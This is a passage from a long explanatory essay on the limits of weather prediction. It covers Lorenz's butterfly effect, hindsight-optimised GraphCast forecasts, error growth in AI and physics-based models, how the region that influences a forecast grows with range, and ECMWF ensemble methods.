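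In 2026, global forecasts pass that test for nine or ten days. AI models now match or beat the best physics-based ones over this range, and leading forecasting centres have begun to run them routinely. The models learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead, and they forecast further ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huawei's Pangu-Weather stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days when it predicted the pattern of pressure about five kilometres up. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models outperform physics-based ones for up to ten days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

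The practical limit and the limit in the twin experiments therefore differ by about a week. Lorenz told an interviewer in 2007 that forecasts had reached one week, which he had not expected, and that useful two-week forecasts might be possible in another twenty years or so. Nineteen years later, forecasts reach roughly a week and a half. Averages over many forecasts stay useful for longer, with some skill for about 23 days by one estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite, but an average does not give the exact weather on a particular day.

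### Errors in the large features come first

Halving the grid spacing of a weather model would close little of that gap if Durran and Gingrich are right about where the errors come from. They point to a second experiment in Lorenz's 1969 paper that most later researchers overlooked. In the famous experiment, Lorenz put the initial error only in the smallest eddies. When he instead put an error of the same energy only in the largest features, predictability disappeared just as fast.

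In turbulence with a −5/3 spectrum, errors spread from large features to small ones even faster than from small to large. If a forecast puts a storm slightly out of place, it soon gets the eddies within the storm wrong as well. Once the errors in those eddies saturate, errors spread to larger features as if they had started in the smallest eddies. Someone who looked at the forecast after a few hours could easily blame the small eddies, because the errors first become conspicuous there.

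Large features of the weather have far more energy than small ones, so an error of a given energy is a much smaller fraction of the energy at large scales. Durran and Gingrich calculate that an error of 0.2% of the energy at a scale of 400 kilometres degrades a forecast as much as a 100% error at 10 kilometres. They also consider butterflies all over the world flapping in coordination, which makes air movements at a scale of 10 centimetres completely unknown. The forecast would be degraded just as much by an error of a billionth of one per cent at 400 kilometres, which is far smaller than the error in any weather service's estimate of the wind at that scale.

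The comparison with real storms supports this. Durran and Gingrich ran 100 detailed forecasts for each of two winter storms on the US East Coast in 2010, with starting errors that reflected the available observations. The errors were largest at the largest scales, and they grew there within six hours, too soon for errors to have spread up from smaller scales. The simplified model reproduced this growth well, so Durran and Gingrich used it for tests that would have needed much more computing with the detailed one. When they removed all the initial error below 400 kilometres, the forecast after six hours was practically the same. When they removed the error above 400 kilometres instead, errors at a scale of 100 kilometres took about three times as long to reach a third of their maximum.

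The detailed forecasts lasted only 36 hours, and the simplified model has no storm clouds and none of the large-scale instability that makes winter storms grow. The comparison is therefore good evidence about forecasting snow a day ahead, but much weaker evidence about forecasting the third week. It also doesn't remove the limit, because in this model an error of any size at any scale eventually spoils the forecast. But forecasters should measure the large features first, because as long as those have ordinary measurement errors, measuring them more precisely improves the forecast more than any knowledge of the small ones.

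### Month-long forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim, of the University of Washington, dispute the two-week limit. They asked whether any starting state lets a model follow the weather that really happened, and for how long, whereas twin experiments measure how fast two similar states drift apart.

They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that predicts six hours at a time, on a one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres at the equator). Each trial began with a state from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with ERA5 for the following days, and calculated how a small change to each starting value would alter the total error. Then they shifted all the values slightly to reduce the error and ran the forecast again. After up to 100 rounds on the first two days, they extended the target period by three days and continued,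 because the search tends to get stuck if it targets the full period from the start.

They repeated this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, with a target of two weeks. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than forecasts from the original ERA5 states. The reduction ranged from 77% to 91% across the starting times.

For 61 of the dates, one every six days, Vonich and Hakim then matched 32 days of weather. These forecasts were as accurate on day 15 as the ordinary ones on day 5. They stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days in the variable that GraphCast predicts best, the height of the middle atmosphere's pressure surface, and remained measurably better than the ordinary forecasts until day 33. Matching more than two weeks required adjustments too fine for 32-bit numbers, so the longer runs used 64-bit ones.

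The horizon formula predicts this need for more digits. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of almost identical states, the differences doubled about once a day from the third day on. At that rate, a small difference would grow more than ten-million-fold over 27 days if it never saturated. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent clouds or small eddies, so the extra range in these runs comes entirely from more exact values for large features.

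Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the starting states required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim say they have proved that good starting states exist, but that finding them in real time is an open problem. With more than ten million adjustable numbers and access to the later weather, the method might be able to fit anything. They reply that the adjustable numbers amount to only 1.6% of the values that the 32-day forecasts had to match. In twelve trials with a different reconstruction of past weather, which GraphCast had not trained on, the forecasts improved at least as much.

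The adjustments are also no larger than typical errors in such reconstructions, and on average they make physical sense. They strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other researchers had already found signs that ERA5 makes it too weak. But adding this average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 or 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

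As a better check, Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a model that played no part in producing them. Its forecasts improved most at four days, where the error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the information, because it does not take vertical wind as an input and starts from one moment, whereas GraphCast starts from two. Even so, the difference suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than for errors in ERA5. In an earlier trial on a single heatwave, the improvement had transferred much better, so the larger sample weakened the evidence that the adjustments correct errors in ERA5.

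Even if the states had transferred perfectly, the existence of a good starting state would still be weaker evidence about the small eddies than it first appears. Motter and Campbell defended Lorenz's computer runs by appealing to shadowing, the property that a slightly different start can make up for small disturbances at every step. In the real weather, eddies that GraphCast does not represent constantly disturb the large features. A starting state chosen with hindsight could allow for these disturbances in advance, even if they were strong enough to ruin any forecast made without hindsight.

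### AI models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for the question, because AI weather models seem to lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023 with Pangu-Weather and a physics-based model, as Palmer describes. They ran pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a typical measurement error, and then pairs that differed by a thousandth of that. In the physics-based model, the tiny differences at first grew much faster than the ordinary ones, especially at high resolution. Pangu-Weather showed no such rapid growth. Selz and Craig's 2026 follow-up found that it was also missing from AI models of very different designs, including NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations.

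These models are still chaotic, but tiny errors in them all grow at the same rate, as in Lorenz's three-variable model. In his 1969 argument, smaller errors grow faster.

Chen and colleagues compared four newer AI models, each of which produces a set of possible forecasts, with the European Centre's physics-based system. They used 50 forecasts from each model, all for the five days from 26 June 2021, when strong thunderstorms occurred over North America. In all four AI models, the scale at which errors were largest increased over time, so upscale error growth does occur in them. At scales of 4,000 kilometres and above, the spread between forecasts also grew realistically.

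Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce the fast initial growth of small-scale differences, but the evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a scale of 400 kilometres, its forecasts started with differences that had less than a tenth of the energy of those in the European Centre's forecasts, and these did not grow to the expected level. In the other three models, the differences at that scale were already saturated at the start, so they could not grow quickly. Because the study used a single starting date, it adds rather little to what Selz and Craig had found, though it does show that forecasts can be skilful even when the flow of energy between large and small features is wrong.

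Palmer argues that the models lack the effect because it is absent from their training data, in which the errors in small features have already saturated. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a broader cause, the *coarse-graining* of the data, meaning that the data describe the atmosphere by large-scale averages at widely spaced times and omit the fine detail. They also argue that coarse-graining is a major reason AI forecasts are so good.

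Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran their cleanest test on a set of equations that Lorenz devised in 1996. The equations have 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale processes. The exact equations show the butterfly effect. The team trained twelve neural networks that differed only in the data they were given from this system. Some were trained on just the slow variables at long intervals, as real AI weather models are, and others on every variable at every step. The networks with complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on slow variables alone. In the network with the coarsest data, the largest Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of the true value.

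The better-informed network forecasts worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones. It never has to predict the fast variables themselves, so it makes no errors in them that could spread to the slow ones.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Huawei trained four separate versions, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the 24-hour version on its own, tiny errors grew slowly and the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour version, tiny errors grew fast, starting in the smallest features, and the forecasts were useful for 2.0 days. Part of this loss could arise because the 1-hour version takes 24 steps for every day of weather and can add an error of its own at each one. It also generates more small-scale variation than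 real weather contains, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues call its behaviour butterfly-like and don't claim it is the real butterfly effect. The twelve networks are better evidence of the trade-off, though they come from a toy system.

Coarse-graining also explains why Hassanzadeh and colleagues could train AI models to run the weather backwards. A model that forecast ERA5 weather 9.1 days into the future had a counterpart that reconstructed it 6.5 days into the past. Physical equations cannot do this because friction and mixing erase differences as time runs forward, so in reverse the equations magnify the smallest errors until the calculation blows up. The AI model's ability to run backwards suggests that it has learned the behaviour of a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

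### What each side infers about small detail

Vonich and Hakim infer that errors in large-scale weather come mostly from errors in the large-scale starting state, and that small features may affect large ones only weakly. If so, the absence of rapid small-scale error growth in AI models may be a sign that such growth matters less for large-scale weather than physics-based models imply, rather than a defect. They stress that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere for a month, not just another run of GraphCast.

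Palmer draws the opposite conclusion from the same absence. He argues that because AI models do not contain the physics of the butterfly effect, their behaviour cannot show how much the real atmosphere depends on small detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard coarse-graining as an advantage for predicting the large features of next week's weather, but as a fault for finding the limits of predictability, because it removes the small scales through which errors grow. They add a caution that also applies to Palmer's side: most of what meteorologists believe about error growth comes from physics-based simulations, which have shortcomings of their own.

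The physics-based twin experiments still seem the better guide to the intrinsic limit, because their models at least include the process in dispute. However, their figures of 15 to 20 days are estimates, and Vonich and Hakim have given good reason to doubt that the true value is known to within a few days. They suggest an experiment that would help settle the matter, which is to run their adjusted starting states in a physics-based model fine enough to simulate clouds. If the forecasts went wrong in the second week as usual, the small eddies would be the likely cause, provided that the model's own faults could be ruled out. If the forecasts stayed accurate for a month, Lorenz's limit would be in serious doubt.

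Premise 2 is weaker than the butterfly example suggests on either view, because the useful amount of fine detail doesn't keep growing as the forecast gets longer. If Vonich and Hakim are right, a longer forecast of large-scale weather mainly needs more precise measurements of the same large features. If Palmer is right, it also needs measurements of smaller features, but each halving of the smallest size measured helps less than the last, and going smaller soon becomes hardly worthwhile.

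## How the region that affects a forecast grows with its range

A longer forecast may also need data from a wider area. The *domain of dependence* of an outcome is the part of the present state that can affect it. The spatial version of premise 2 holds only if this region keeps growing as the forecast extends further ahead.

### A region that grows at a fixed speed

In the simplest model, differences spread at a speed v. Nothing further away than vt can then affect the outcome within a time t, so the domain of dependence has a radius of vt. In d dimensions, the number of variables inside it grows in proportion to

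(vt)^d

On a surface, doubling the range of a forecast quadruples the number of variables it depends on. This is far slower than exponential growth. But a network may have no fixed dimension, and where firms pass shocks to one another, the number of firms that can affect the outcome could multiply at every step.

Google's engineers used this rule to design a neural network that forecasts rain up to eight hours ahead. *MetNet* (2020) explains that rain moves about one kilometre a minute, so the network needs data from 480 kilometres beyond each side of its target area. *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021) tested the rule on a successor, which forecast rain over a square 512 kilometres across. The team cut the input area in stages and recorded when the forecasts got worse. Data from more than 256 kilometres beyond the edges of the square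 improved forecasts three to four hours ahead. Forecasts five to six hours ahead needed data from at least 512 kilometres beyond the edges. These distances imply speeds of about 65 to 100 kilometres an hour, compared with about 60 in the design rule, although the team tried only four input sizes.

An ordinary Lyapunov exponent gives the rate at which a difference grows, but not where it goes. Robert Deissler and Kunihiko Kaneko therefore introduced the *comoving Lyapunov exponent*, which the review *Predictability* describes. Suppose that someone makes a tiny change δ₀ at one place, and an observer leaves that place at a steady speed v. After a time t, the difference at the observer's position is roughly

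δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λ(v)t)

If λ(v) is positive, an observer moving at speed v sees the difference grow. A fast enough observer outruns the difference, and λ(v) is then negative. The edge of the growing region moves at the speed v\* where λ(v) is zero, so v\* is the speed to use in the vt rule for tiny differences.

A simple case shows how growth and spreading combine. If a difference grows at a rate λ while it diffuses like dye in still water, its size at a distance x is roughly proportional to e^(λt − x²/4Dt), where D measures how fast it diffuses. Setting x equal to vt gives

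λ(v) = λ − v²/4D, so v\* = 2√(λD)

Diffusion alone would spread a disturbance over a distance proportional to the square root of time, but growth at its leading edge makes it spread at a constant speed. The domain of dependence therefore grows faster in a more unstable system, though λ must quadruple to double the speed.

Wind changes the shape of the region. In flowing air or water, a difference may die away at every fixed place but grow as it travels downstream, which *Pattern Dynamics of a Coupled Map Lattice for Open Flow* calls a convective instability. The domain of dependence then lies upstream of the target instead of all around it. Large disturbances can also spread faster than v\*, according to *Error Propagation in Extended Chaotic Systems*, but only if the growth rate rises with their size. In turbulence, the growth rate falls as disturbances get larger.

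### Storms an ocean away

Much of the weather outside the tropics travels in Rossby waves, the large meanders of the jet stream. In seven winters of data, *Downstream development of baroclinic waves as inferred from regression analysis* found typical wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres and periods of about four days, so a crest moves about 1,000 kilometres a day. Each disturbance also sends energy ahead and sets off a new one downstream, so a group of waves can advance faster than any crest in it.

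This matters to forecasters who plan *targeted observations*, extra measurements taken where they should most improve a particular forecast. Aircraft have dropped instruments over the oceans for this purpose, and on average the data have improved forecasts one to three days ahead. Majumdar, Sellwood and colleagues (2010), in *Characteristics of Target Areas Selected by the Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter*, looked for the best places to measure up to a week ahead. For each of 20 episodes of severe winter weather in North America in early 2007, they combined 145 forecasts from three forecasting centres. They calculated how much an extra measurement at any point would reduce the error over North America from the way differences among the forecasts developed.

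In half of the episodes, Majumdar and colleagues could trace a distinct target back to the area near Japan four to seven days beforehand. For a snowstorm that brought blizzard or winter storm warnings to 15 US states, one of the two main targets a week ahead lay off southern Japan. This target moved east by about 12 degrees of longitude a day, roughly the speed of a single wave crest. Another target appeared over eastern China five days ahead and moved 20 degrees a day. The average for groups of waves, which they take from earlier work, is about 30 degrees a day, or 2,400 kilometres at a latitude of 45 degrees.

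These targets were calculated, and nobody took the extra measurements. The method can produce false links between distant places. It marked a second area over eastern China three days before the same storm, and Majumdar and colleagues doubt that an influence could have crossed the Pacific in that time. The targets were least coherent when a stationary high-pressure system blocked the flow.

Failed forecasts also provide evidence about the region that affects a forecast. In *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe*, Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues (2012) collected 584 failed six-day forecasts from 1989 to 2010, all made with one version of the European Centre's model. They counted a forecast as a failure if its anomaly correlation over Europe was below 0.4 and its typical error in the height of the middle atmosphere's pressure surface exceeded 60 metres.

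When Rodwell and colleagues averaged the starting states of these forecasts, they found a significant trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains and a high over Canada, but nothing significant over Europe. The air over the United States also tended to be unstable, as it is before large clusters of thunderstorms. They then picked out 84 later starting times with both the trough and the unstable air. Six days after these starts, errors over Western Europe were about 30% larger than usual. The thunderstorms seem to slow the trough's movement east, and if a model simulates them incorrectly, the error can travel across the Atlantic. *The Role of Continental Mesoscale Convective Systems in Forecast Busts* followed such errors in the summer of 2015 and found that they moved downstream as a growing Rossby wave.

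An increase of 30% makes American thunderstorms a risk factor for European forecast failures, but falls well short of fully explaining them. In *'Forecast busts' over Europe in ERA5 reforecasts*, Hauser, Parsons and colleagues (2024) found much the same starting pattern with a newer model. But in *Investigating the dynamics of error growth in ECMWF medium‐range forecast busts*, Lillo and Parsons found that failures are most common in September and October, when tropical storms often turn north-east in the central Atlantic.

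Magnusson (2017), in *Diagnostic methods for understanding the origin of forecast errors*, traced the sources of three severe failures in six-day forecasts for Europe. He reran each forecast while pulling it towards the real weather inside a chosen box, to see whether the forecast for Europe improved. For a failure in March 2016, correcting everything from the middle of the Pacific to 75 degrees west made very little difference, but extending the box to 60 degrees west, over the western Atlantic, improved the forecast greatly. The other two errors came from Canada and the tropical eastern Pacific. The sources therefore lay at very different distances from Europe, even though the forecasts had the same range. The vt rule gives an upper limit on how far away the source of an error could be, and the actual source may be much closer.

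### Weather from beyond the edge of the map

Regional models depend even more plainly on distant air. They cover part of the globe in fine detail and take the weather at their edges from a coarser forecast of a larger area. In 1985 Richard Anthes and colleagues found that small differences between starting states hardly grew in a regional model, which seemed to contradict Lorenz. Nutter, Stensrud and Xue (2004), in *Effects of Coarsely Resolved and Temporally Interpolated Lateral Boundary Conditions*, review the usual explanation, which is that the simulations received identical weather at their edges, and this weather swept the differences out the other side as it blew through. The effect was stronger in smaller regions. At one kilometre a minute, air crosses a region 1,000 kilometres wide in 17 hours, so a forecast for two days ahead depends largely on what was outside the region at the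 start.

Nutter and colleagues isolated the effect in a simplified model. For each of 100 cases, they ran ten slightly different forecasts over a large domain and over four smaller areas inside it. In the smaller areas the forecasts stayed too similar, even when each received different weather at the edges, because the boundary data were too coarse to bring in small-scale differences. Boundary conditions can also matter in a system that is not chaotic. In *Characterization of the spatial complex behavior and transition to chaos in flow systems*, Falcioni, Vergni and Vulpiani describe flows with no positive Lyapunov exponent that behave irregularly because they are sensitive to what enters at the boundary.

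Some influences travel much faster than the weather. *Lateral Boundary Conditions*, a set of university lecture notes, describes two simulations of Europe and northern Africa that differed only at the edges. Within six hours, the height of the middle atmosphere's pressure surface differed by more than 5 metres across much of the map. Wind could not have carried the change that far in six hours, so the notes attribute it to fast gravity waves (buoyancy-driven ripples in the air) or to numerical noise. A difference of 5 metres is much smaller than the 60 metres in Rodwell and colleagues' definition of a failure, but it can grow. Using a single speed v is a simplification, because a faint influence may arrive early and take days to become important.

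### Few patterns, many places

An *adjoint model* shows which parts of the starting state matter to a forecast. The forecaster runs a weather model forward and chooses one feature of the result, such as the temperature over a city. The adjoint, a linear version of the model that runs backward, then calculates how a small change in each starting value would alter that feature. One backward run maps these effects across the whole starting state, but the linear approximation usually fails after about five days.

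Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, made such maps for the average temperature in a small target area of a simulated fluid heated from below, the same kind of system that Saltzman studied. At the earliest time, the sensitive region was a long band to one side of the target, along the edge of a current that later flowed into it. As the target time approached, the band shrank towards the target.

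AI weather models can produce similar maps without a separate adjoint, but a model that forecasts accurately can still produce inaccurate maps. Chen, Zhan and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same fluid. Maps from the network with the best forecasts had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the adjoint's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The network with the second-best forecasts scored about 0.3, no better than the one with the worst.

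Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, checked their AI model's sensitivity maps with a second method. As the forecast ran, they replaced its values in one part of the atmosphere with the real ones. Correcting the tropics, which cover about a third of the Earth's surface, had a negligible effect on medium-range forecasts for the middle latitudes. The maps also showed little influence from the tropics. Correcting the stratosphere and the lowest layer of air helped substantially. These results show what happens on average in a coarse model, and the tropics can still occasionally be the source of a very bad forecast, as in one of Magnusson's three failures, which began in the tropical Pacific.

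Before making their month-long forecasts with hindsight, Vonich and Hakim studied a single heatwave in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), using a longer forecast range than an adjoint can handle. On 30 June 2021, temperatures in parts of the region were more than 25°C above the June average. GraphCast's forecast from ten days earlier had put a trough where the hot ridge of high pressure formed. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state to reduce the error in that region alone, and the new forecast had about 90% less error. The largest changes to the starting state were about 1°C in temperature and 1 metre per second in wind.

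They then removed all features smaller than about three degrees of latitude from the changes to the starting state, which eliminated over 99% of the adjustable numbers. Pangu-Weather's forecast from the simplified state was almost as good as from the full one. The heatwave therefore depended, at least in these models, on a small number of broad patterns. This fits older findings, cited in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026), that the growth of forecast errors can concentrate in a few combinations of variables.

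A forecast that depends on a few patterns can still depend on many places, because one pattern can stretch around the globe. Vonich and Hakim's heatwave study does not settle how much of the globe mattered. Their search algorithm, Adam, rescales its steps so that values with little influence can move almost as far as important ones. This could explain why typical changes across the whole map were nearly as large when they targeted the Pacific Northwest as when they targeted the whole world, so those changes do not establish that the forecast depended on conditions everywhere. Brunstein, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of optimal atmospheric predictability using machine learning-based forecasting models*, also consider it unclear how physically meaningful such adjusted states are.

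Even when conditions in a few places have most of the influence on the outcome, a forecaster cannot watch only those places, because they change with the flow and finding them requires a forecast over a much wider area. Someone who wanted to change the outcome could concentrate on a small region, but would first have to monitor a large one to find it.

### The pull of a distant electron

Colliding particles are an extreme case, because gravity has no maximum range. In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry calculated that, if gas molecules obeyed Newton's laws exactly, a molecule's path would depend on the pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe after about fifty collisions. In ordinary air, fifty collisions take less than a hundred-millionth of a second.

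The idealised pinball machine, in which errors grow at least fivefold at each bounce, shows why the number is so small. Suppose that the ball rolls at one metre per second and a person of 70 kilograms stands a metre away. The person's gravity shifts the ball by about six trillionths of a metre between one disk and the next. After about 14 bounces, the shift has grown to the radius of a disk. If the person stands a kilometre away, the pull is a million times weaker, but this delays the effect by fewer than nine bounces. In general, the distance r at which a given mass matters after N bounces grows as

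r ∝ 5^(N/2)

This is exponential growth, whereas the vt rule gives a radius that grows in proportion to time.

In principle, a forecaster who measured the gravitational field around the gas exactly enough would not need to know anything about Berry's electron. The pull that acts on the molecule left the electron billions of years ago and is already part of that local field. Gravity travels at the speed of light, which covers only about two metres in the time that the fifty collisions take, so nothing that happens to the electron now can affect the molecule within that time. Berry's example is thus another case of needing more decimal places, rather than a survey of the universe. The example is also purely classical. Quantum uncertainty would make a real molecule's path unpredictable within the first few collisions.

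### Paris tomorrow, next week and next month

The domain of dependence for the weather in Paris grows with the forecast's range and then stops growing. At the latitude of Paris, 30 degrees of longitude a day is about 2,200 kilometres. If influences arrived from every direction at that speed, tomorrow's weather would depend on about 3% of the Earth's surface. Most of the weather comes from the west, so the important part of that area is mainly over the Atlantic. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) maps how one AI forecast of rain around Paris depended on winds high in the atmosphere. For the first step of the forecast, the sensitive area was over northern France. By the fifth step it had broadened, but the strongest influences were concentrated near the Atlantic coast.

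For next week's weather, the same calculation gives a region covering 87% of the Earth's surface. It extends upstream as far as the Pacific just east of Japan. The 87% is an upper estimate, because influences cross the tropics less easily than they travel along the jet stream. The region covers the whole globe after about nine days, so next month's weather cannot depend on a wider area than the weather ten days from now does.

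Longer forecasts can still benefit from data on other variables. Air soon loses most traces of its starting state, but the oceans, soil and ice change slowly and continue to affect the air above them. Unusually dry soil appears to have contributed to the 2021 heatwave, and sea surface temperatures already matter in Perkan and colleagues' sensitivity maps. Chen, Zhan and colleagues examined a model that uses a year of ocean and atmosphere data to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, with useful skill up to 20 months ahead. The model forecasts the average temperature of a large patch of ocean, which is much easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

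In the atmosphere, the region that affects a forecast grows with the forecast's range for a little over a week. Beyond that, the useful additional information is about slower parts of the system, many of them in places that the shorter forecast already covered.

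## Ensemble forecasts, averages and two kinds of dependence

Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, even in the region that matters most to a forecast. They therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and use the differences among the results to judge how much to trust them. Ensembles provide everyday evidence that the weather is sensitive to its starting state, but much less evidence about how much of the present a forecaster needs to know.

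### How to build an ensemble

The European Centre (ECMWF) has run ensembles since November 1992. Its *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the physics-based version in use since May 2026. Twice a day, ECMWF runs 50 forecasts from altered starting states and one from an unaltered state, all to 15 days. Once a day, it also runs a coarser set of 101 forecasts to 46 days.

The Centre begins by estimating the present state of the atmosphere 50 times. Each time, it adds random noise to the observations, scaled to their estimated errors. The 50 estimates should then differ from one another about as much as any of them differs from the real state. In tests, these differences alone did not represent the uncertainty well enough, so the Centre adds a further set of alterations, which it chooses because they will grow fast. If x is a small change to the start and Mx is what it becomes after 48 hours,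 these patterns are the ones that maximise the ratio

(energy of Mx) / (energy of x)

Singular vectors are the small changes to a forecast's starting conditions that grow fastest over a set period. ECMWF calculates 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics and five for each of up to six tropical areas, then gives each forecast a different random mixture of them. While the forecasts run, the model also randomly varies 27 uncertain elements in its treatment of clouds, radiation, turbulence and other processes too small or complex to simulate directly.

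The fast-growing patterns are necessary because the model's state consists of about a billion numbers, and 50 purely random alterations could easily miss the few combinations that strongly affect the forecast. If the forecasts then stayed close together, nobody could tell whether the weather was unusually predictable or the alterations had missed those combinations.

### Checking the spread against the error

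An ensemble is reliable if the real weather behaves like one more forecast in the set. Suppose that 50 forecast temperatures and the real one are all independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². The expected squared error of the ensemble's average is then

σ² (1 + 1/50)

Over many forecasts, the mean squared error should therefore be about 2% larger than the variance within the ensemble. If it is much larger, the ensemble's spread is too small. One bad forecast is weak evidence of this, because the real weather should occasionally fall outside even a reliable ensemble.

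ECMWF's first ensemble had this fault in the northern summer. According to Buizza, in *The ECMWF initial ensemble perturbation strategy*, the fastest-growing patterns in that season were mostly in the southern hemisphere, so forecasts for the northern hemisphere stayed too close together. The Centre fixed this by calculating the patterns separately for each region. Forecasts for the tropics also had too little spread until 1998, when the Centre began to vary the model's physics at random.

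A matching spread is not enough, because a forecaster who always repeated climatology could pass the same test. Forecasters therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives for forecasts x₁ to x_N and a real value x as

CRPS = (average of |xᵢ − x|) − ½ (average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|)

The second average covers all pairs of forecasts, including each forecast paired with itself. Lower scores are better. If two forecasts are 10°C and 14°C and the real temperature is 12°C, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Two forecasts of 14°C would score 2, because both are wrong by 2°C and there is no difference between them to subtract. Forecasts of 4°C and 20°C would score 4, although they have the same correct average as 10°C and 14°C. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) points out that scoring only the ensemble's average would miss this kind of difference.

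As an ensemble runs, its forecasts first separate along the fastest-growing patterns, then scatter in more complicated ways. Eventually they differ as much as the weather on the same date in randomly chosen years, at which point the spread has reached climatology. If climatology has variance σ², a single forecast then has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the forecast and the real weather vary independently. The average of a large ensemble has an expected squared error of σ², but by then it is just the usual weather for the date, and the initial measurements no longer improve the forecast.

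### Ensembles from AI models

Altering the starting state of an AI model that gives one forecast does not by itself produce a good ensemble. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues cite a test in which three ways of altering Pangu-Weather's starting state all produced too little spread. Newer AI models learn to generate the spread themselves.

GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, is a diffusion model. For each 12-hour step, it starts from random noise and refines it into a weather map that could plausibly follow the two previous maps. Different noise gives a different forecast. ECMWF's AIFS-ENS instead adds random numbers to its internal representation of the atmosphere. Its developers trained it to minimize a version of the CRPS, which penalizes both inaccurate forecasts and a spread that is too wide or too narrow. According to a presentation by Magnusson, its first version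 ran 50 forecasts from the same altered starting states as the physics-based ensemble and one from the unaltered state.

AIFS-ENS has been in routine use since July 2025. ECMWF introduced a second version alongside its new physics-based system on 12 May 2026, because the first version had made worse forecasts from the new system's data. An AI model's forecast can evidently depend on features of the starting data as well as on the weather.

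ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AIFS models had errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based system's in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this extended the forecast range by up to one day, though the AI models still underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones. Haiden (2026) compared how often the two ensembles made large errors in five-day temperature forecasts. Outside the tropics, AIFS-ENS typically made 10 to 20% fewer between December and February, and occasionally 50% fewer, but it was not always better in Europe. According to Buizza, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gained about 1.5 days of range per decade over its first 30 years.

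In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the large-scale differences between AIFS-ENS forecasts started smaller than those in the physics-based ensemble but grew to match them within about 12 hours.

### Why spread does not measure how much matters

A wide ensemble spread shows that the outcome is sensitive to something the forecaster does not know about the initial state, or about the physics if the ensemble varies that too. It does not show how much of the present the outcome depends on. An ensemble for Lorenz's three-variable model would also scatter over every kind of state the model visits, even though its initial state consists of only three numbers.

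ECMWF alters the whole globe at once, so a forecaster can't tell from a wide spread over Paris whether the differences came from the Atlantic or the Pacific. To find out, a researcher has to alter places separately or calculate a sensitivity map. ECMWF also selects at most 130 fast-growing patterns from a state of a billion numbers, which is sensible for estimating uncertainty but poorly suited to surveying everything that could matter. In the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, all the forecasts start from the same unaltered weather, and the spread comes entirely from random numbers inside the model.

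### Changing a detail and knowing a detail

The word "depend" in premise 2 has two meanings. An outcome has a *causal dependence* on a detail if changing the detail would change the outcome. It has an *informational dependence* on the detail if knowing it to an achievable precision would improve the forecast. As the forecast horizon lengthens, an outcome is more likely to have one kind of dependence without the other.

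Lorenz's doubling rule for numbers between 0 and 1 illustrates both kinds of dependence. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the number will be above one half after 20 steps. The starting values that lead to "yes" and those that lead to "no" form alternating bands, each about a millionth wide, so moving the start by the width of one band reverses the answer. But a measurement of the start to the nearest thousandth leaves about a thousand bands possible, half of them "yes" and half "no", so a forecast based on it is no better than a coin toss. For a forecast three steps ahead, the bands are an eighth wide, and the same measurement nearly always gives the right answer.

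The bands halve in width with every step, so smaller and smaller changes can alter the outcome. A measurement of any fixed precision eventually becomes useless for predicting it.

Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that this loss of relevance is what distinguishes chaos from other kinds of unpredictability. Her argument rests on a property called mixing, in which any group of neighbouring states eventually spreads through all the possible states like a drop of ink in water. If A is what a measurement reveals about the state at the start, and B is an event at a later time t, mixing means that

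P(B at time t | A at the start) → P(B) as t → ∞

A quantity that doubles forever also magnifies errors, but it isn't mixing. An early measurement remains useful because its percentage error never grows.

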